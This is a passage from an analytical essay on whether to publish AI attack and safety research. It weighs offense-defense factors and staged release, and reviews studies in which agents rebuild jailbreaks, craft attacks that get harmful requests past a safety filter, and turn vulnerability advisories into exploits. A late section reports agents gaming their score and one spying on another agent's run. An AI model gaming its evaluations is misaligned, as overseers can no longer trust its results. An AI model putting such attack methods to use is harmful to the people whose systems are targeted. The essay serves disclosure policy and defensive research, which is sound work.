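Many alignment researchers think following that advice would do more harm than publishing does. Leo Gao, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, replied to Leake that the field already suffers because people are afraid to say things, and suffers more when they become afraid even to think about capabilities. He added that researchers learn a lot about alignment by understanding how the best capabilities researchers expect to succeed.

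MIRI's experience seems to suggest the opposite, since its researchers thought more freely in private, but they could still talk to each other. The two observations are consistent if researchers need colleagues to argue with but not a public audience. That would be an argument for private groups, which the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan recommended in his own reply to Leake. Members would share work internally, consider its side effects and then release it in stages. Such groups wouldn't help a newcomer who doesn't belong to one and may need public work to get in.

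Gao and Chan also doubt that withholding research prevents much. Gao argued that good capability ideas are hard to find, and that the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct. People at AI companies, Gao said, ignore most ideas they hear unless strong experimental evidence or a respected researcher supports them. Chan added that testing ideas makes up most of capabilities research, and that outsiders overestimate how new their ideas are because the leading companies keep so much secret. He thought that alignment work had produced very few capability insights, if any.

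Automated research loops weaken this reply because testing an idea takes less staff time. A company that would never have assigned a person to try an idea from a forum post might let an agent try hundreds of such ideas. The change is greatest for ideas that an agent can test in a small experiment. Ideas that show their value only in a very large training run are still expensive to test, so companies will choose among them carefully.

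Outsiders also can't check whether withholding works, since nobody can tell whether a withheld paper would have made any difference. MIRI admitted that donors who see less of its work have more trouble judging whether to support it. Chan pressed Leake for clear examples of alignment research that had helped capabilities. He suggested that if the examples were too dangerous to publicise, a trusted third party could confirm that they exist without revealing the details.

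## The case for deciding by type of result and by reader

People who favour deciding case by case think a table of test scores and working attack code are too different for one rule to cover all safety papers. They would also let some readers see material that others can't, so they usually argue about which parts of a result to release, when, and to whom.

### What the balance depends on

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gave this position a framework. A paper can help some people misuse a technology and also help others protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that which effect is larger depends on factors that vary by field, so no general answer covers all of science.

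One factor is counterfactual uplift, which is how much publication adds to what attackers would have learned anyway. If they would have discovered a technique themselves or heard of it from each other, publishing it adds little to their power. The same comparison applies to defenders.

Another factor is how well each side can understand and use the knowledge. The most skilled attackers would probably have found the technique independently, and the least skilled can't use it even with the paper, so most of the added harm comes from those in between.

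Defenders can use what they learn only if an effective defence also exists or is within reach, and it gets to the people at risk. Publication can help by drawing in more researchers to look for one. If no defence is possible, a paper mostly helps attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had taken over conclusions from computer security without checking whether these factors were the same in AI. A software company can easily send a patch to every user, which is a large part of why disclosing software flaws often favours defence. Many misuses of AI don't exploit a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples include synthetic video that impersonates people, facial recognition aimed at vulnerable groups and drones that disrupt air traffic. No software update can stop people from believing a fake video. They concluded that nobody can assume publishing AI research favours defence,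 and that AI researchers should borrow ideas from several fields, but they didn't conclude that the research should be secret.

Much of today's safety research concerns flaws in AI systems themselves, which are more like software flaws than those examples were. A company can update a hosted model but not the downloaded copies of an open-weight one, so the same jailbreak paper can favour defenders of a hosted model and attackers of an open-weight model.

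The framework weighs only misuse against protection, so it covers D and M in the earlier sum but leaves out K, the harm from faster capabilities. The forum post *Link and commentary: The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* noted that Shevlane and Dafoe never use the term "differential progress", meaning advancing protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. Someone deciding whether to publish a training method has to estimate K separately, and it may be the largest term for such methods.

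### How agents change each factor

Agents make independent discovery easier, as the maintainer whom Schneier quoted found. As more attackers get agents like his, a paper adds less to what they know, which lowers M. Easier discovery also lowers D, but perhaps by less, because defenders need to know about all the serious weaknesses and so have more use for other people's discoveries than attackers, who need only one that works.

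Agents have their largest effect on who can use a paper. A person who couldn't have followed a jailbreak paper can now give it to an agent like those in *Jailbreak Foundry*, so more low-skilled attackers gain from publication. A small company with no security team gains in the same way. Agents make much less difference to papers that leave a lot to judgement, like those in *PAPERBENCHX*.

Agents change the prospects for defence least. They can draft and test a patch, and they might discover a defence that people have missed, but they can't install either on somebody else's systems. Lack of skill used to keep many attackers from using a paper even when no defence existed, but that matters less now. This suggests that whether a defence is available decides more cases than it did in 2020.

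### Releasing part of a result

Researchers and companies have several ways to publish less than everything. Each aims at a different part of the sum.

| Instrument | Effect on D − M − K if it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after private notice | Raises D and lowers M, because makers can fix the flaw first | Useless if there is no fix, or if nobody knows whom to tell |
| Gated access | Lowers M while keeping most of D | Excludes good readers whom the gatekeeper doesn't know |
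| Research-only licence | Lowers M, and lowers K if it bars commercial use | Binds only people who obey licences |
| Results without test items | Lowers M if the items are dangerous, and lowers K if developers would have trained on them | Outsiders can't check the test |
| Published sample of a test | Restores some of the D lost by hiding the rest | The publisher may choose flattering items |
| Sharing only among laboratories and governments | Lowers M, and keeps the part of D that comes from their own repairs | Does little about K |

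Sharing results within a group of laboratories and governments, as in the last row, suits attack research better than training methods. Sharing an attack among large AI companies keeps it from most criminals. But if the shared result is a training method that also makes models more capable, the other companies are the readers most able to build stronger systems with it.

Hiding test items also limits contamination. Publishing some of them then gives outsiders some idea of the quality of the rest, but only if the sample is random. UniPat AI, for example, released 12 of the 93 tasks in *PAPERBENCHX*. If nine of the 93 were faulty, a random sample of 12 would include at least one faulty task about 73% of the time. Publishing the agent's transcripts for the sampled tasks would also let readers see whether it failed because the task was hard or because the software broke.

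How much gated access helps depends on the risk of a leak. In this invented example, a team has written a set of dangerous test questions and can release them in three ways.

| Invented release | D | M | K | D − M − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of results, for everyone | 4 | 1 | 0 | +3 |
| Full set, for approved groups | 7 | 1 | 1 | +5 |
| Full set, for everyone | 10 | 8 | 3 | −1 |

Approving a limited number of groups looks best. Now suppose that one of them leaks the questions. Attackers and competitors get everything, while most defenders outside the approved groups don't hear about it, so D stays at 7 and the total falls to 7 − 8 − 3 = −4. If the chance of a leak is *p*, the expected total is

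$$5(1-p) - 4p = 5 - 9p$$

This is better than publishing the summary as long as *p* is below about 22%. If each group independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the team can approve about 25 groups before the summary becomes the better choice. Whether real access controls keep leaks that rare is an empirical question.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried another kind of partial release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text more fluently than earlier systems. In February, OpenAI described the model in a paper but released only its smallest version. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It released two intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

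OpenAI planned to lower M by giving other people time to prepare. During those nine months, it worked with outside researchers to study possible misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. Critics thought the company had exaggerated the danger to get attention, and complained that academics couldn't check its claims. Others doubted that the delay would achieve much, and in August two recent graduates announced that they had trained a model of the same size.

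When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused it without anyone noticing. Nobody released a similar model all at once, which could have helped tell these explanations apart. OpenAI did show that a company could release a model in stages and explain its reasons along the way. The release also started a debate about disclosure in AI, which Shevlane and Dafoe joined with a paper less than a year later.

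A staged release works only if the stages differ in risk. GPT-2's stages did, because larger versions wrote more convincing text. A paper about an attack is harder to divide, because even the shortest useful description may be enough for an agent to carry out the attack.

### What researchers promise in ethics statements

Papers on attacks against AI agents now often include a short statement about what the researchers have released and why. Two statements from 2026 show how much these choices differ.

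Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, handled an attack on AI agents as a security researcher would handle a software flaw. Before releasing any materials, they notified the providers of every model they had tested and the makers of four browser agents and two detection products. Each notice included a defence and began a ninety-day embargo, a familiar period in software security, with more time where a fix was under way. After the embargo, people can request the complete attack materials under research-use terms. The paper includes the full defence, so that defenders needn't wait, and one example of each kind of attack. Each example has a fictitious target and uses placeholders for real names and places.

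This plan treats each part according to its risk. The defence came out first because it is of little use to anyone but defenders, and the ready-made attack materials come last. But requests go to one team member's email address, and the statement gives no criteria for approving them. An agent might also be able to produce similar materials from the printed examples, so the embargo may protect less than it seems to.

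Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose differently for the benchmark in *LITMUS*, whose 819 cases test whether agents will carry out dangerous operations on a real computer. In their statement, they accept that people could use the dataset and its attack templates against working systems. Their main safeguard is a research-only licence that forbids offensive use outside controlled research settings. The paper links to the complete dataset and code, with instructions detailed enough to repeat the experiments. The statement doesn't mention notifying the makers of the tested agents in advance.

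A licence like that may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it won't stop a criminal. This matters less for material that attackers could find anyway. Of the benchmark's 117 basic cases, 62 come from public vulnerability databases and published security reports, so their release probably adds little to M. The other 702 cases combine the basic ones with attacks that the team designed. The licence treats both groups the same way, but someone deciding by type of result could have published the basic cases openly and restricted access to the new attacks.

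*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* withholds all its templates, so other teams can check the argument but would have to write their own templates to repeat the work.

These statements are promises by people who want to publish, and reviewers have little way of checking whether a team later vets requests carefully. One reader of *Link and commentary* worried that risk frameworks could lead people to fill in a checklist and pass on responsibility instead of thinking about a new threat. The post's writer replied that Shevlane and Dafoe's factors organise a person's thinking without reducing it to a checklist. He added that even a crude checklist may be an improvement where researchers would otherwise barely consider the risk. That seems right for a student team's first attack paper, but it's less reassuring for a large laboratory, which has the resources for a proper review.

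### What the laboratories keep back

The largest AI companies have described their publication rules mostly in general terms. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less over time, and that sharing safety research would become more important. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish its capabilities work because it doesn't want to speed up progress in the field. Both companies were deciding by type of result, and both treated safety research as a type to share.

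Evaluations are harder to classify, because a test for dangerous knowledge may itself contain that knowledge. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, commits the company to publishing test results when it releases a major model, but allows it to redact or summarise them to protect safety or its intellectual property. Readers can't tell which reason explains a given redaction. They face the same difficulty with Google DeepMind's reported embargo on strategic papers, where former staff suspected commercial motives. A confidential audit could confirm the reason for each cut.

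### The White House's unpublished framework

In the summer of 2026, the US government had to decide how much to publish about its own tests. An executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework for examining the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete, but it wouldn't disclose the contents or who had seen them (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Staff went through it with invited companies the next day. These included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that there was no plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

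Some of this secrecy has an obvious purpose, because the June order provides for classified benchmarking of advanced cyber capabilities, and detailed tests of that kind could help an attacker. But The Next Web reported that the framework itself is unclassified, so the government is also withholding material it hasn't judged secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a few leaked details, including that the government would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that officials from several offices would take part in reviews.

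Critics of the decision had different concerns. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Semafor, in *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, that it amounted to a licensing system behind closed doors. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* came closest to Shevlane and Dafoe's argument. It accepted that the government should classify details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but argued there was no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

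The sum supports that distinction. Publishing actual test items could raise M a lot, and developers might train on them, whereas publishing a definition adds almost nothing to M. The exact thresholds are harder to judge, because a company that knew them might adjust its model to score just below them. The White House gave no reason for its decision, so outsiders can't tell whether this was its concern.

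Secrecy is also a bigger drawback for D here than it is for an attack paper, because the companies that are supposed to follow the rules can't read them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered, or which "trusted partners" would get early access to them. Semafor reported concern that companies left out of the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wants the text published, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Choosing readers can favour large companies even if nobody intends it, because officials already know them.

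A Semafor columnist took a milder view of the decision. He agreed that secret approval doesn't inspire confidence, and pointed out that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety that way. But he thought the government had little to hide because methods for testing these models were still so immature, and that people should worry more about that than about what it was hiding. If he's right, publication would reveal few secrets and might bring in outside researchers who could improve the tests.

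The government may be withholding results as well as methods. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal body that tests advanced models, to stop publishing its assessments in June. The Center had published more than 40. The Standing is a small tracking site, so this claim needs better confirmation.

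The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom-of-information law and sued to get it. In September the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed only a very small part of the framework, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Six companies signed a separate agreement with the president on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page in which the companies promise risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations. The agreement would give selected outsiders a role in checking the companies, but that would not let the public see how the government judges a model.

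Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model for government review and called the process "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even say that one took place. Outsiders therefore can't count the problems the reviews have caught, and they would need that count to estimate D.

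## How much published attack methods help automated attackers

Whether to release an attack paper, its code or neither depends largely on M, the harm from added misuse. Nobody can measure M directly, but several teams have compared agents that had more published material with agents that had less. The difference in performance is a rough estimate of how much the extra material helps whoever runs the agent, whether attacker or defender.

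### What the original code adds to the paper

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang and colleagues gave their agents both the paper and the original researchers' code for 22 of the 30 attacks, and only the paper for the other eight. They then tested each rebuilt attack under conditions as close to the original paper's as they could, and compared its success rate with the original's.

On average, the agents' versions scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers had reported. This average understates how much the results differed, because scores above the papers' cancel out scores below them. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the paper to 20 points above, and the average gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points.

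The procedure also raised the average, because a second agent tried to repair any version that scored more than 10 points below its paper's figure, but nobody revised versions that scored too high. Six attacks got this second try, and their average shortfall fell from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without these repairs, the overall average would have been about 1.5 points below the papers' figures.

The agents built five attacks twice, once with the original code and once with only the paper's text. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with the 77.0% reported in the papers. The eight text-only versions averaged 4.5 points below their papers, while the other 22 versions averaged 2.0 points above. This second comparison is weaker because the two groups contained different attacks, and the text-only ones may have been harder to copy.

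Most of that 20-point difference came from two of the five attacks. The code added about five points to each of the two simplest attacks and 49 points to the most elaborate. Fang and colleagues think the code mostly supplies small details that a paper leaves out, such as default settings, and seldom adds a new idea. They chose some of the five attacks because the agents' versions had outperformed the papers' by the most, so the typical benefit of the code is probably smaller.

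Publishing a paper but withholding the code achieves very little for simple attacks, but it would hinder attackers more for the most elaborate one. The version of that attack built from the text alone worked about half the time, while the version built with the code worked every time. An attacker with only the paper would therefore need more time or skill to improve the attack, on top of the half-hour spent rebuilding it.

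The team describes 30 reproductions without saying how many it attempted, so it's unclear how many papers the agents failed to reproduce. One timing figure in an appendix covers "completed runs", so some runs may not have finished. If the team left out failures, the success rates apply only to papers that agents can reproduce, and the share of jailbreak papers they can reproduce is unknown. The team also considered only papers that reported results on either of two standard sets of harmful requests, and the system was limited to text jailbreaks that don't need access to a model's internal calculations.

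The average time of 28.2 minutes also leaves out some human work. The agents built each attack on a shared library, which supplied 82.5% of the code for an average attack. That library is now public, so the next user doesn't have to write it. Individual attacks took between 3 and 96 minutes. In a sample of 12, each used about 3.9 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), but most were repeats, which cost little to process.

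Agents from the leading companies did this work, but an attacker might prefer a model that no company can monitor. The team partly tested whether an open-weight model could do the same work by replacing one agent at a time with Kimi K2.5. When Kimi wrote the plan for the most elaborate attack, the success rate fell from 100% to 46%. On a simple text-only attack, it rose from 79% to 82%. Kimi did better as the programmer, where success rates changed by between −8.4 and +4.8 percentage points across three attacks. The team never replaced all the agents at once, so it's hard to say how well an attacker could do with open-weight models alone.

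### Old attacks on newer models

Reproducing an old attack accurately is of little use if the attack no longer works. Most of the published results that Fang and colleagues tried to match came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge each time. The average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on the newer GPT-5.1, and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

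Those averages understate what an attacker could do with the whole collection. An attacker can run every attack and keep the best, so the highest success rate matters more than the average, and a developer has to stop every attack. Six of the attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but one worked 94% of the time. Half the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but one worked 82% of the time.

The averages may be lower because companies trained their newer models against published jailbreaks. In that case, publication helped defenders, and some of the drop belongs in D. But newer models may also refuse harmful requests better for reasons unrelated to these papers. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing published attacks with equally strong attacks that the developers had never seen. The study also tested no model newer than GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced.

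### A research loop with one earlier method or 33

*Claudini* (2026) asked agents to invent attacks better than the published ones. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, worked in an automated research loop with a fixed computing budget for each round. It started with working code for 33 published methods and a record of how well each had done. All the new attacks need access to a model's internal calculations, so outsiders can use them only on open-weight models.

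The best-known result concerns GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter that decides whether a message is safe to pass to another model. The agent developed its attacks on a single harmful request. The team then tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method got 48% of these past the filter, while attacks from two separate runs of the loop got 75% and 80% past it.

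With 40 requests, 80% is 32 successes and 48% is 19, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to explain. The gap may still be somewhat inflated, because each run had 100 rounds and the team reported the version with the highest success rate on the same 40 requests. The team also simplified some of the older methods to compare them on equal terms, and a few might have done better in their original form. An appendix gives 40% for the version that the main results list at 75%, without explaining the difference, but the 80% result comes from the other run.

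A second test was fairer to the older methods, because the team automatically tuned 25 of them for 100 rounds each. The target was a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. The best tuned method succeeded on 82% of the test cases, while the best agent-written attacks succeeded on all of them. The agents had developed those attacks on other models and for a different task.

Agents can improve on the published attacks they start with. To find out how much they depend on those attacks, the team compared the full loop with a reduced version. In the full version, agents had code and past results for all 33 methods and started from the strongest, while in the reduced version they had only one method, from 2023. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each tried both versions. Their task was to make Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, produce strings of ten random tokens.

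The score was a loss, which is lower when the model finds the target string more likely. With one method, the best loss was 2.12 for Opus and 6.03 for GPT-5.5. With all 33, it was 0.12 and 1.06. If the loss is an average over the ten tokens, the typical probability of each correct token is

$$p = e^{-\text{loss}}$$

and the probability of the whole string is $p^{10}$. If the loss is a sum over the tokens, $e^{-\text{loss}}$ is already the probability of the whole string.

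The paper formally defines the loss as a sum over tokens, but its results make sense only as averages per token. Qwen2.5-7B chooses from roughly 150,000 tokens. If it assigned them all equal probability, its loss would be ln(150,000), or about 11.9, for each token and about 119 for a string of ten. The weakest published methods scored between about 11 and 18 on this model. If those scores are averages, the methods achieved almost nothing, whereas if they are sums, even the worst method came fairly close to success. An appendix also divides the loss by the number of tokens when it describes one of the best attacks.

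| Agent | Published methods supplied | Best loss | Typical probability of each token | Probability of the whole string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2.12 | 12% | 6 in 10 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 0.12 | 89% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6.03 | 0.24% | practically zero |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 1.06 | 35% | 1 in 40,000 |

These probabilities are approximate because each loss is an average over several strings. They also come from the strings the agents practised on. On new strings, the attacks developed with the full library had losses of 0.26 for Opus and 2.10 for GPT-5.5, or probabilities of about 77% and 12% per token. There are no matching figures for the runs with one method.

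Which agent gained more depends on the measure. The library multiplied the probability of each token by about seven for Opus and by more than 140 for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5's attacks almost never produce the whole string, with or without the library, while the library raises Opus's success rate from almost zero to roughly one in three. A large improvement in an agent's score can therefore matter less in practice than a smaller one that makes its attacks work.

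### How to read the comparison

In the runs with one method, the agents could still draw on other published work because they kept their internet access. Although nobody told them to look for earlier work, Opus found another published method online and downloaded a second model that the method needed. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the method it had been given. Both models had probably also seen some of this research during pretraining. The comparison therefore probably understates how much published work as a whole helped the agents.

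This experiment may overstate how much attackers would gain from papers alone. The library contained working code in a common format, with a score for every method, and the agents started from the best one. An attacker with only the 33 papers would first have to implement and score the methods. *Jailbreak Foundry* shows that agents can do much of that work, though the attacks they build from text alone are sometimes weaker.

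The agents may also have put in different amounts of work. GPT-5.5 used about 260 million tokens with the full library and 154 million with one method. It spent about 19 minutes on each experiment with the library but only 4.5 without it, perhaps because it had less to try. *Claudini* also appears to report only one run for each combination, so luck could explain some of the difference. The gaps are large enough that their direction is probably right, but repeating the runs could easily change their size.

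Opus did surprisingly well with one method and no library. It reached a loss of 2.12, lower than the 3.78 of the strongest of the 33 methods at its standard settings, but not as low as the best result from automatic tuning, about 1.4. A capable agent with one method and a search engine can therefore recover some of the benefit of a curated collection, but in this test it remained far behind an agent that had the collection.

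Most of the improvement came from combining parts of older attacks and adjusting their settings. The team saw no fundamentally new ideas, though it thinks a more flexible loop might produce some. This is close to a test of the assembly argument, the view that the danger lies in combining many publications. It isn't a full test because that argument concerns details that are harmless separately, and every part combined here came from something that was already an attack.

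The comparison also shows little about the effect of any single paper, because it adds 32 methods at once. Opus and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had the best results in the full version, and both arrived at the same combination of two techniques published in 2024. If that is typical, a few papers provide most of the help an automated attacker gets from published methods. A reviewer in 2024 would have struggled to tell which two techniques to worry about.

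The *Claudini* team released its attacks and code, using the common argument that attackers would find the weaknesses anyway. Its own experiment only partly supports this argument. Opus found some of the missing work, but GPT-5.5 made almost no progress without the library. An attacker with an agent like GPT-5.5 would have needed someone else to collect the methods first.

### Agents with and without a description of the flaw

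Software security offers a simpler, though older, comparison. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known weaknesses in open-source software. Fourteen came from CVE, a public catalogue that gives a short description of each weakness. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 in at least one of five attempts when it was given the descriptions, and one without them.

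Without the description, the agent had to find the weakness itself. It identified the right one in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. The description therefore seems to have helped the agent exploit weaknesses as well as find them. Memorization doesn't explain the result, because 11 of the weaknesses became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those when given the description.

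The 87% figure allows for five attempts per case. A single attempt with the description succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average, or about $8.80 per success. The team estimated that an expert would cost $25. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but the agent succeeded in 13 with the description and only one without it, which is a large difference.

The drop from 87% to 7% is best read as a 2024 result, because GPT-4 is now several generations old and agents have become less dependent on descriptions. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), teams of agents in a follow-up by some of the same researchers exploited weaknesses that nobody had published. A description is therefore no longer essential, but we can't tell from this alone how often agents succeed without one or how much one would still help them.

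Later work shows that agents can cheaply reproduce attacks from public information. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-Genie, a group of agents that sets up a vulnerable copy of a program and tries to reproduce the attack on it. CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 catalogue entries from June 2024 to May 2025, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per entry. In an earlier project that the paper cites, experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or nearly ten hours each.

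Besides a description of each vulnerability, CVE-Genie's agents received the source code of the vulnerable program, the code of the fix, any linked security advisories and, if one existed, a published example of the attack. An agent counted as successful whether it followed a published example or worked out the attack from the fix. The 51% success rate therefore measures how well agents use the whole public record, and we can't tell from it which part a publisher could usefully have withheld.

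Some details of an attack method are difficult to withhold. When the maintainers of open-source software repair a flaw, they normally publish the repair, and agents can use it to locate the flaw. A vague description of the flaw would then protect users less than it seems to. How much less depends partly on how soon attacks follow and how fast people install the repair.

A CVE entry describes a flaw in particular versions of one program, so it becomes less useful to attackers as people update. A jailbreak method can work on many models, including ones that didn't exist when it was published, as some of the attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* did. A paper on a general method may help attackers for longer than a CVE entry, even if it helps them less with any one target.

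### What attackers would gain in practice

Researchers ran the agents in all of these experiments, and some had to step in. GPT-5.5 found a loophole in the random-string task that lowered its loss without producing a better attack, and the *Claudini* team told it to stop using the loophole. In one run, Opus started to game its score after about 95 versions, and those gains disappeared on new requests. In another, GPT-5.5 looked at what a Claude agent was doing on the same computers and tried to build on it, so the team restarted the run from an earlier point. Someone without research experience might not notice such problems and could end up with an attack that seems effective but doesn't work.

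However, the agents needed no special access. *Claudini* used ordinary subscriptions costing between $20 and $200, with five high-end graphics processors for each run. An organised criminal group could afford this, though a casual troublemaker could not. A skilled attacker might also guide the agent towards better ideas, so these results are not an upper limit.

None of the success rates measures harm. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, an attack usually counts as successful when another AI model classifies the answer as breaking the rules. The answer may still be wrong, or no better than what a search engine would return. In *Claudini*, an attack on the filter succeeds when the filter labels a dangerous request as safe, but the model behind the filter could still refuse it. Making a model print ten random tokens causes no harm. Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested the agent on isolated copies of programs,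 with no security team trying to stop it. To get from these figures to M, an analyst would also need to know how many people would try the attack, what they could do without it, and how often a success leads to damage, none of which these studies measured.

They also don't show what would have happened if one particular paper had stayed private. Researchers could investigate this with *Claudini*'s setup by removing one method from the library at a time, running the loop several times without it and checking whether the results get worse. They would have to switch off internet access and use a model whose training ended before the paper appeared. Five runs for each of the 33 methods would mean 165 runs of up to 100 experiments each, which would be expensive but mostly automatic.

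Even that experiment would not account for independent rediscovery, because the library can't contain what other people would have worked out in the meantime. It would measure how much a paper helps an agent that already has all the others. The benefit may be small for most papers and could be large for a few.

Published attack methods also help defenders. Any developer can run the loop against its own system before release, and *Claudini* argues that this should be the minimum test for a new defence. The test is much harder when the agent has all 33 methods than when it has only one, so withholding the library would weaken developers' tests as well as attacks.

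## Whether defenders can act on published weaknesses in time

Defenders gain from a published weakness only if the fix reaches users before an attack does. The developer has to write the fix and users have to install it, while attackers have to turn the description into a working attack. In the earlier hypothetical of 100 companies, whether the paper did good or harm depended on which came first. Security firms have tracked how long fixes and attacks take in ordinary software for years, but there is much less data for AI models.

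### The ninety-day rule

A researcher who finds a serious software flaw usually reports it privately and gives the maker up to ninety days to release a patch before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, made this deadline popular. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argues that it no longer makes sense. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists the four assumptions that he thinks it rests on:

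1. The person who found the flaw is probably the only one who knows about it.
2. Anyone else who finds it will take their time.
3. The maker has a comfortable head start on writing the patch.
4. Once the patch is out, attackers need days or weeks to work out an attack from it.

Anand's evidence against the first two comes from a flaw he reported in April 2026, which let people order from an online shop without paying. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, and he asks how many others had found it and kept quiet.

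His evidence against the third is Dirty Frag, a flaw in Linux. Its discoverer, Hyunwoo Kim, had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors so that they could prepare patches together. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft saw attacks within a day.

Anand tested the fourth assumption by asking a language model to help him work backwards from published security patches for React, a widely used web framework, to an attack. After about 30 minutes he had a working denial-of-service exploit, which makes a program unavailable without taking control of it. He says AI did most of the work.

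These are single cases. Many people will find an easy flaw in a shop's checkout, but this is weak evidence about flaws that take an expert weeks to find. The React test was one attempt by someone with more than ten years' experience, against a test program on his own machine, and a denial of service is often easier to achieve than a takeover. The test also concerns a different delay from the other examples. The ninety days run from the private report to publication. An exploit like the React one leaves users less time to install the patch once it is out, and a shorter deadline wouldn't give them more.

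### Attacks within a day of disclosure

Sysdig, a company that sells security monitoring, documented two very fast attacks in the spring of 2026. In both cases it set up honeypots, which are decoy machines running the flawed program, within hours of the public advisory.

The first flaw was in Langflow, a popular program for building AI agents. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the first attack arrived about 20 hours after the advisory. Six internet addresses attacked the honeypots over two days, but four of them sent identical attacks and probably belonged to one operator. The second flaw, three weeks later, was in Marimo, a much less popular tool for writing Python notebooks. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that the first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. Within 13 minutes of the first attempt, the attacker had copied a file of fake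 passwords and keys. Another 125 addresses examined the honeypots in the first 12 hours without attacking.

Sysdig found no public attack code for either flaw at the time. Attackers needed only the advisories, because both flaws were very easy to exploit once someone knew where they were. Withholding code would have protected nobody, just as it does little to prevent the simplest jailbreaks.

A honeypot can miss earlier attacks on real machines, so the true gaps may have been shorter. But attacks can continue after the first one. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Advisories Are Now Exploit Specs. Act Accordingly* reports 662 attacks on Marimo from 11 addresses over the following days, so a company that updated on the third day probably still avoided some of them.

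Sysdig puts the median time for an organisation to install a patch at about 20 days. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of the remaining organisations install it every 20 days. The share still unprotected after *t* days is then

$$2^{-t/20}$$

| First attack after | Organisations still unprotected |
|---|---|
| 63 days | 11% |
| 30 days | 35% |
| 5 days | 84% |
| 20 hours | 97% |
| 9 hours 41 minutes | 99% |

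On these assumptions, most of the damage came when attacks sped up from months to days. Going from 20 hours to 10 exposes hardly anyone new, because almost nobody installs the patch within 20 hours. For the same reason, small improvements by defenders won't help much against the fastest attacks. An organisation that cuts its patching time from 20 days to 10 is still far too late in a case like Marimo, though it would be in time for many slower attacks.

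### What the averages measure

Several organisations publish figures for the time to exploit, and people quote them together as though they measured the same thing.

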